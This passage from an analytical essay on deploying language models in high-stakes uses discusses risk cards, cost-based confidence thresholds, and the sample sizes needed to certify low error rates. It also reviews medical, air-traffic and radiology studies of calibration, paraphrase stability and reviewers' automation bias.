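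An older proposal, *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), tried to make the assessment of each application more systematic. It suggested a shared collection of cards, each describing one way generated text can do harm. A card lists the kind of harm, who suffers it, and the conditions in which it occurs, along with example prompts and outputs. To assess an application, a team picks the relevant cards, tries to make the model produce each kind of harmful text, and records what happens.

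The cards can show that the same sentence is harmless in one product and dangerous in another, which a composite score can't. However, they describe harms in detail without estimating how often those harms will occur in use, so a deployer can't calculate from them whether the expected harm is acceptable.

### One model, two jobs

Suppose a bank is considering one language model for two jobs. The first is drafting internal notes, such as minutes of staff meetings, where a mistake costs as much as two reviews. The second is screening loan applications from individuals, where a mistake costs as much as 20 reviews, as in the earlier example. The acceptance threshold is therefore 0.50 for the notes and 0.95 for the loans.

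The table applies these prices to the models from that example, with 10,000 cases for each job and costs measured in reviews. "Brittle" means that rewording cuts accuracy from 90% to 80% while the model's confidence stays the same.

| | Internal notes | Loan screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely category under the AI Act | Minimal risk | High risk |
| People check everything | 10,000 | 10,000 |
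| Calibrated, original wording | 2,000 | 6,800 |
| Overconfident, original wording | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Calibrated but brittle, reworded | 4,000 | 26,000 |
| Overconfident and brittle, reworded | 4,000 | 40,000 |

For the notes, even the worst model saves more than half the cost of checking everything. Calibration makes no difference, because every answer from either model is above the threshold. The bank needs little more than an accuracy above 50%, with enough extra to cover the running costs. For the loans, only the calibrated model on familiar wording is worth using. A single tier for the model would be wrong for one of the two jobs, and the bank can't use the legal category alone to decide which model to buy.

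The bank should therefore first identify the use and the harm an error could cause there, then test whether a particular model is good enough for it.

The loan column also shows why a bank shouldn't decide alone how much an error costs. Suppose a wrong result costs the bank as much as 20 reviews, but the applicants' losses, such as a home they couldn't buy, bring the total to 200. The threshold then rises to 0.995. The calibrated model's highest confidence is 0.97, so a person should check every application, at a cost of 10,000 reviews. If the bank counts only its own losses, it lets the system act on 8,000 applications and calculates a total cost of 6,800. When the applicants' losses are included, the 240 undetected errors bring the true cost to 50,000. Applicants bear most of the harm but have no say in the threshold, which is a good reason for the law to intervene.

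Other rules may prevent the bank from using the threshold. OpenAI's policy would require human review of the loan decisions, and EU data-protection law limits purely automated credit decisions. The AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but this needn't mean that someone checks every case.

The note-taker can also become high-risk through a change in how staff use it, even if the model stays the same. If staff start using it to summarise meetings with loan applicants, the notes become part of the credit decision. In a similar case involving benefits, the draft guidelines exempt such a summary if the official was at the meeting and can check it. If the summaries also start to include comments on whether the applicant can repay, the tool probably becomes high-risk.

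### Should the law set the numbers?

The best argument for fixed limits is that nobody can enforce "appropriate" consistently. A provider that chooses its own pass mark can choose one that its system already meets, as Maiorano did with the 80% mark for completed tasks. Two lenders selling loans to the same people could have very different error rates and both call them appropriate. A fixed limit would also protect people whose losses don't appear in the provider's accounts and let buyers compare products.

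Regulators set numerical accuracy limits for some devices. The FDA has a rule for continuous glucose monitors that work with other devices, such as insulin pumps. For readings below 70 mg/dL, the lower 95% confidence bound on the share within 15 mg/dL of the true value must exceed 85%. Because the limit applies to the confidence bound, a company can't pass with a small, lucky sample. The rule sets separate limits for other glucose ranges, so accurate readings in a safe range can't make up for inaccurate ones in a dangerous range.

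But glucose monitors all do the same job, and a laboratory can check their readings. Language models do thousands of jobs, and a limit that suits one can be meaningless for another. Suppose 4% of a bank's borrowers default, and a law requires a model to have 95% accuracy, have an ECE of at most 0.05 and keep 95% of its accuracy when inputs are reworded. A program that predicts "will repay" for everyone with confidence 0.96 passes all three tests. It is right 96% of the time, perfectly calibrated and unaffected by wording, but it identifies none of the borrowers who will default.

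Credit poses a further problem because a bank finds out whether the people it accepted repay, but not whether those it refused would have. It therefore can't directly measure how many of its refusals were mistaken, and a legal limit on mistaken approvals and refusals combined would rest partly on guesswork.

A limit on ECE would be especially easy to meet without improving the model, because a provider could lower the figure by grouping the answers differently. To prevent this, the law would have to prescribe the whole measurement method, and might need amending whenever researchers found a better one. Models also improve faster than legislation changes. A minimum accuracy based on the models of 2024 would now be far too low for many tasks, and providers might treat it as all that the law requires.

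Strict limits also need a lot of evidence. A 5% limit requires at least 45 error-free cases, while a 0.1% limit requires at least 2,302. A large bank could label that many cases for each language and each new version of the model, but a small provider might not be able to. The rule would then favour large companies regardless of whose system was better.

These objections are strong against a single limit for all language models, but much weaker against limits for particular uses. For loan screening, a regulator could prescribe the test, require separate results for good and bad borrowers, and cap the upper confidence bound on the error rate among applications the system handles alone. To apply that cap to refusals, the lender would have to grant a small random share of the loans the system would have refused and see how many borrowers repay. That costs money, but without it neither the lender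 nor the regulator can know how many people the system wrongly turns down.

A regulator that can't yet justify a specific threshold could at least require providers to publish their own before testing, with their reasons and the number of test cases. Article 9 already requires providers to define thresholds in advance. Publishing them would let outsiders challenge lenient ones, and after a few years the regulator would have real figures from which to set a limit.

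## Is the evidence strong enough for high-stakes use?

A test of ordinary size can show that a model makes an error less than about once in a few hundred cases on one well-defined task. That is enough evidence for some serious uses, especially where people now make mistakes more often, but far too little where a single error could kill someone. Good calibration and robustness scores don't make the evidence strong enough for those uses, because they are averages over the same few hundred or few thousand cases.

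### How many cases without an error?

Suppose a model gets n independent test cases right without a single error. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. To rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons to remember it when someone reports a complication rate of zero. After 100 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be 3%.

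| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error | Time to collect the error-free cases at 300 a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 10 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 | 2.7 years |

A model that errs once in 2,000 cases has half the error rate that a 1-in-1,000 target allows, but it has only a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 2,995 cases without an error. If the system defers some requests and the target applies only to those it answers, the test needs more labelled cases. A system that answers 40% of requests needs about 7,500 requests to produce 2,995 answers.

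Typical test sets are much smaller than this. Princeton's agent tests used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, so an agent that solved all of them could still have an error rate as high as 1.8%. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) used 1,965 questions, on which a perfect score would rule out error rates above 0.15%, or about 1 in 660.

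Industrial safety targets fall on both sides of this limit. The international standard IEC 61508 sets four levels for electronic safety systems that act on demand, such as an emergency shut-off. The weakest level allows failure on fewer than 1 in 10 demands and the strictest on fewer than 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 error-free trials to show. For large airliners, regulators want a system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, so aircraft engineers rely on redundant parts and on analysis of how each part fails, an analysis nobody can yet do for a language model.

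A clinical study from 2026 shows where the limit lies in practice. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, compressed eleven language models so that they would fit on cheaper hardware. Each model had to accept or reject findings that another model had extracted from patient records. Lazem and Teahan used 1,250 labelled decisions and Learn Then Test to choose a confidence threshold above which the compressed model could act alone. They tried 50 thresholds and allowed a 10% chance of wrong certification, so each threshold had to pass at 0.10 / 50 = 0.002. With no disagreements at all, the lowest risk they could certify was

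1 − 0.002^(1/1250) ≈ 0.5%

Choosing a single threshold in advance would have lowered this to about 0.18%. The labels also took unusually little work to produce, because a decision counted as right if it matched that of the uncompressed model. No clinician had to check it, but a mistake by the original model counted as right if the compressed one repeated it. If a clinician needed two minutes per case, checking 2,995 cases would take about 100 hours, and checking 299,572 would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

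One reply is to release the system in stages. The deployer first runs it alongside the people who do the job without acting on its output, then lets it act on a few cases, and extends its role as the error-free cases add up. This works for a target error rate of 1 in 1,000. For 1 in 100,000 it is usually too slow, because a certificate applies only to the version tested and developers replace their models much more often than every 2.7 years. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 four months later.

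Another option is to limit the damage each error can do instead of the error rate. Suppose a customer-service agent can grant refunds of up to $10,000, and the company lowers the cap to $50. If every error costs the maximum, the company can accept an error rate 200 times as high for the same expected loss. A target of 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in 500, and the test needed to check it shrinks from about 300,000 cases to about 1,500.

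Demanding aviation standards of every medical tool would also be unreasonable. Doctors make far more than one error in 100,000 decisions, and a model that errs half as often as they do could save lives. Showing that a model is that much better takes hundreds or thousands of cases, depending on how often the doctors err. But a widely used model's errors are more uniform than those of a thousand doctors. If it misreads one kind of scan, it will make the same mistake at every hospital that uses it.

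### What an average can hide

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, all with confidence 0.99, and gets 100 of them wrong. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But suppose 200 of the questions concern one rare disease and all 100 errors are among them. Patients with that disease get a wrong answer half the time, always with 99% confidence. No confidence threshold would separate these errors from the correct answers, and any summary of the whole test would look excellent.

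Real differences between groups can also be large. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models 2,000 exam questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties, and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. Averaged over the models, ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. ECE is biased upward in samples this small, so both figures are probably somewhat too high, but that bias alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 0.10.

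Testing each group separately requires a separate sample for each one. Establishing an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate in each of the 20 specialties would take about 60,000 error-free cases in total.

Lazem and Teahan ran into this problem with the two kinds of decision in their study. With a single threshold, the overall disagreement rate stayed within the 5% limit, but it was 17.4% among the "reject" decisions of one model, OpenBioLLM-70B. This model rarely rejected anything, so its "accept" decisions dominated the average. When Lazem and Teahan set a separate threshold for each kind of decision, they could not certify any of its rejections. Their results table implies that only about 80 of the 1,250 labelled decisions were rejections, and with these settings a certificate would have needed at least 135 rejections with no disagreements. The system therefore had to pass every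 rejection to the full model. This is sensible, because the rule defers decisions when there is too little evidence about them.

### Naming an error but underrating its danger

Error rates count every mistake equally, although some do much more harm than others. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in air traffic control in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*. Pilots repeat each instruction back so the controller can check it. A pilot who says "climb flight level 350" after hearing "climb flight level 250" may fly into another aircraft's path, while one who adds a filler word has done nothing wrong.

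Chang and colleagues built 1,000 such readbacks, 700 with an error and 300 without. The errors included wrong altitudes, confused call signs and missing conditions, such as leaving out "before ALPHA". Models had to classify each readback as correct or incorrect, identify the type of error and rate the danger on a four-step scale. Forty controllers from China, Singapore and India had helped establish how serious each type of error was.

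GPT-4o mini and qwen-plus were about equally accurate at judging correctness (79.4% and 77.8% of cases), but GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 45.9% of the 1,000 cases, compared with 4.9% for qwen-plus. The danger of a correct readback can't be underrated, so GPT-4o mini underrated 459 of the 700 incorrect readbacks, or about two thirds. It made only 206 mistakes about correctness, so it must have classified at least 253 of those 459 readbacks as wrong and still rated their danger too low.

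These percentages also need a baseline. A model that called every readback wrong would score 70% for correctness, and one that called every readback extremely dangerous would never underrate the danger. A deployer therefore needs to see correctness, underrating and false alarms together.

The same study tested whether models could extract the contents of 500 real instructions. The usual score gives partial credit for every recovered item. Chang and colleagues instead used a geometric mean, in which one missing critical item lowers the whole score. When a model output "flight level 250" instead of "240", a weighted average was 0.68 and the geometric mean was 0.02. On 200 outputs, the geometric mean also correlated more strongly with controllers' ratings (0.68) than the usual score did (0.44). GPT-5.4 scored 0.737 on the usual measure and 0.541 on the geometric mean.

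Including rules and examples in the prompt helped, and GPT-4o mini then underrated the danger in only 4.9% of cases. Chang and colleagues still advise against using any of the tested models in live air traffic control without further validation. They recommend combining better models with deferral, independent cross-checks, human review and monitoring during use.

Severity also makes the sample-size problem worse. If a model errs once in 1,000 cases and one error in 100 is catastrophic, catastrophes happen once in 100,000 cases. A test of 3,000 cases will probably contain none, so the deployer has to look for them deliberately, as Chang and colleagues did by constructing dangerous readbacks. Such a test can show how a model handles known dangers, but not how often they will occur.

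### Tests of language models in medicine

Medicine has more studies of calibration and stability than most high-stakes fields, but few of them measure both. The study by Boie and colleagues measures calibration but not stability. The models it tested ranked differently on accuracy than on calibration. Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth for calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.060, with 88.6% accuracy. GPT-5 did well on both, with 91.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.063.

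*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) recorded confidence and stability on the same cases. A language model wrote ten versions of each of 200 multiple-choice questions, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three automatic checkers, two language models and a clinician screened the 2,000 versions, and 1,761 passed. The study then tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

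Between 7% and 17% of the rewordings changed the model's answer, depending on the model and question set. For 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. On the harder set, Qwen3-8B-Biomedical was the most accurate model but also the least stable by this measure. It got 72% of the original questions right, but on 37% of the questions its answer switched between right and wrong under some wording, so it got between 35% and 63% right under every wording. The most stable model on that set, Qwen2.5-1.5B, switched on 15% of the questions and was right 29% of the time.

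Confidence was a poor guide to which models were accurate or stable. Mistral 7B had a mean confidence of 0.91 on the harder set and an accuracy of 38%, so its ECE must have been at least 0.53. Across the 16 models, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.41 on one set and 0.18 on the other. Models whose answers changed more often had confidence that varied only slightly more. These results compare whole models, so they don't show whether a single model is less confident about the answers that a rewording would change.

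Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested that in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* and got a more encouraging result. Their main model, MedGemma-4B, reads chest X-rays and answers questions such as whether there is fluid around the lungs. They asked it 861 yes-or-no questions about images from a hospital whose data it had not seen in training, along with about five rewordings of each question.

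| | Accuracy | ECE | Questions whose answer changed under some rewording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 78.7% | 0.159 | 74% |
| After fine-tuning for accuracy and consistency | 91.4% | 0.111 | 13% |

For the fine-tuned model, a single uncertainty score computed from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" separated wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.86) and unstable answers from stable ones (AUROC 0.82). Deferring the least certain fifth of the answers cut the error rate among the rest from 8.6% to 3.3% and roughly halved the share of unstable answers. This supports the earlier finding that answers which change easily are wrong more often. The score may work especially well here because a yes-or-no answer has a single boundary, and an answer close to it is both uncertain and easily changed.

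Larger commercial models have the same weakness on difficult images. In *PSF-Med* (2026), rewording the questions changed 19.3% of GPT-5-mini's answers and 22.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Those figures come from the 500 questions on which models changed their answers most often, so they overstate the usual rate.

Real patients reword questions, but they also leave things out or insist on a diagnosis they have read about. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated consultations on 1,273 exam cases with six models. Turning the exam questions into conversations changed each model's accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, but accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient had a biased view of the illness.

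None of these studies linked its scores to what happened when doctors or patients used the model. This is typical of the field. Alkaeed and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, of which 5% used real data and 1.2% measured calibration. We therefore don't know whether lowering ECE from 0.10 to 0.05, or halving the number of unstable answers, would prevent any harm. A staged release could supply this evidence if the hospital recorded the model's confidence on each case and the patient's outcome. Even a short trial on local records can be worthwhile, since it would have shown that the kidney-disease models that worked in India failed in Boston.

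### Equal scores, different measurements

Žliobaitė (2026) argues in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* that two models can match on accuracy, calibration and robustness and still measure different things. This raises a more basic doubt, because people often treat a model's output as a measurement, such as a severity score that doctors compare from one month to the next.

A mercury thermometer and an electronic one work differently, but we say that both measure temperature because they agree. If they disagreed more as the temperature rose, we would conclude that at least one was faulty. In a trained model, training rather than a designer selects the link between input and output. It selects one of many possible links that predict about equally well, and a different training run or data source may select another. Žliobaitė calls a measurement stable only if all the versions of the model that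 the same procedure could reasonably have produced agree on the same cases.

Two models can have equal scores and still disagree. In a made-up example, the true temperatures are 5, 15 and 25 degrees. Model A's readings are 6, 15 and 24, and model B's are 4, 15 and 26. Their mean squared errors are identical, but the temperature rises by 18 degrees from the first reading to the last in A's readings and by 22 in B's.

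Žliobaitė found this pattern in real data. Two simple models estimated air temperature from partly different sets of chemical sensors. On later data, after a gap in time, they had similar errors and calibration, and they lost similar amounts of accuracy when Žliobaitė added noise to the inputs. But the difference between their readings varied systematically with the true temperature.

This example is weaker than the general argument. Žliobaitė chose the sensors to produce two good models that relied on different signals, and neither was a language model. A more detailed standard test would also have revealed the problem. If the gap between the two models' predictions depends on the true temperature, at least one model's errors do too, and plotting those errors against a real thermometer's readings would show this. The argument is strongest where no instrument can measure the true value, as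 with a patient's distress or an applicant's suitability.

In a similar case from the X-ray study, Sadanandan and Behzadan trained five versions of a model that reads text and images, changing only the random starting point. The five versions were right 78% to 87% of the time on images from the hospital used for training, and 52% to 92% of the time on images from the other hospital. The 91.4% in the table is near the top of that second range, so a hospital that repeated the training once couldn't count on getting the same result.

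Žliobaitė accepts that a model can be useful for predictions and decisions without being a valid measuring instrument. Validity matters when someone interprets the score itself, tracks it over time or replaces the model that produces it. The remedy is to run several versions of the model on the same cases and examine where they disagree. A clinic that switches models could score the same thousand patients with both before comparing new scores with old ones.

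### Free text has no agreed answer key

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions with a fixed list of answers. In many high-stakes uses, the model writes a letter, a summary or a plan, and there is no standard definition of correctness or confidence for these. Hu and colleagues describe the main workarounds. A tester can group answers that mean the same thing and add up their probabilities, or split a long text into factual claims and check each one. They point out that the results still depend on what the tester decides to count.

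Whether a model counts as calibrated can depend on whether evaluators score individual claims or whole outputs. Suppose a model writes summaries of ten claims each, assigns every claim a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated on individual claims. But if a summary counts as right only when all ten claims are right, and errors are independent, about 35% of summaries are right, so a confidence of 0.9 in a whole summary is far too high. Checking claims also can't reveal omissions, because a discharge letter can leave out a penicillin allergy without containing a false statement.

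Long answers take so much time to check that testers often use another language model as the judge, and its mistakes limit what the test can prove. If the judge misses 30% of errors and finds none in 2,995 cases, the tester can only conclude that the true error rate is below about 1 in 700. If it also marks 1% of correct answers as wrong, it will report about 30 errors even when all 2,995 answers are correct, so the test can't establish an error rate of 1 in 1,000. The tester first has to compare the judge with human experts on enough wrong answers to estimate how many it misses.

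Narrowing the use often helps more than improving the score. A hospital could have the model fill in a form with fixed fields (drug, dose, allergies) and let fixed software turn the form into a letter. Each field then has a right answer and can have its own threshold, and an empty allergy field can block the letter. This doesn't work for advice or explanations, where the wording itself matters, so a person with the relevant knowledge still has to read the text.

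### Tuning a model to its tests

Every test becomes weaker evidence once developers use it to choose or train a model. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions that all have a true accuracy of 90% and keeps the one that does best on a set of 200 questions. By luck alone, that version will score about 94%. The developer can avoid this inflated score by keeping a second set of questions aside and using it only once, on the final version.

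Training on the same kind of test is harder to guard against, because it does improve the model, though perhaps only on that kind of test. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,853 further readbacks, and the accuracy of their danger ratings rose from 24–38% to 91–94%. The test errors were artificial and came in a few known types, so the models probably learned, in part, which label goes with which type. Live readbacks will contain errors that fit none of these types.

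Accuracy can also improve while the most dangerous kind of error becomes more common. For one of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct danger ratings rose from 24.4% to 93.6% after training, but the share that were too low also rose, from 3.1% to 8.0%. Before training, most of the model's wrong ratings were too high.

Fresh questions from real use are the best protection, because a developer can't train on requests that nobody has sent yet. Monitoring can supply them if people check a random sample of the accepted answers, but rare errors take a long time to show up. If one accepted answer in 1,000 is wrong and people check 5% of accepted answers, they will find on average one error for every 20,000 accepted answers. Complaints and incident reports can reveal severe errors sooner, but only after the harm has happened.

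### Do reviewers catch what the model defers?

Human review is the usual reply to nearly all these objections, and EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But review helps only to the extent that reviewers catch the system's mistakes. Experiments suggest that people often accept wrong suggestions they would not have come up with themselves, a tendency known as automation bias.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, the cases that a deployer would send to review. The model was wrong on 76 of them. On those 76, 61% of the people who saw its two leading answers adopted one, and 22.0% of these people answered correctly, compared with 28.9% of those who rejected the suggestions. So reviewers corrected only about a quarter of the model's errors. The questions were hard for people too, and automation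 bias explains little of the result, because people who rejected the model's suggestions did almost as badly as those who adopted them.

In the earlier example with 10,000 requests, the calibrated model defers 2,000 answers, 760 of them wrong. If reviewers correct only a quarter of those errors, 570 remain, and the total cost rises from 6,800 to 18,200. That is only slightly less than the 20,000 cost of acting on every answer without review.

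Specialists are also vulnerable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
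| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The size of the effect is hard to dismiss, even though the suggestions came from the experimenters rather than a real model and few products hospitals buy would be wrong 30% of the time. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that a randomised trial found significant automation bias among physicians who used a language model, even when it was wrong.

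Withholding doubtful suggestions is one possible remedy. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Of the system's 135 predictions, 107 were always shown and were mostly right, while the other 28 could be withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but the clinicians also missed more conditions that were present. Perhaps some of them took the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. When the system withholds a prediction, it should therefore display a clear message that it has not assessed the case.

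Deployers can also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the model's answer. This takes more time, but it keeps the answer from shaping their first opinion. Deployers can measure how well review works by planting known errors among the deferred cases and counting how many the reviewers find. To decide on deployment, *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates the model and its review process as one system and picks the cheapest arrangement that meets a reliability target.

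Measuring the two parts separately could reduce the sample-size problem. Suppose people review every answer. If 299 test cases show that the model errs at most 1% of the time, and reviewers miss at most 10% of errors, then at most 1 answer in 1,000 is still wrong after review. Reviewers can demonstrate that miss rate by finding all 29 errors planted in a test. The deployer can then be at least 90% confident in the combined result after 328 cases, while a direct test at the same confidence would take 2,302.

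The calculation assumes that reviewers find the model's real errors as easily as the planted ones. Crude planted errors would make review look much better than it is, so the deployer should plant mistakes that the model has made. Reviewers may also do much worse than the calculation requires. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists misread 54.5% of the mammograms. Reviewers who missed errors at that rate would reduce an error rate of 1% only to about 0.5%.
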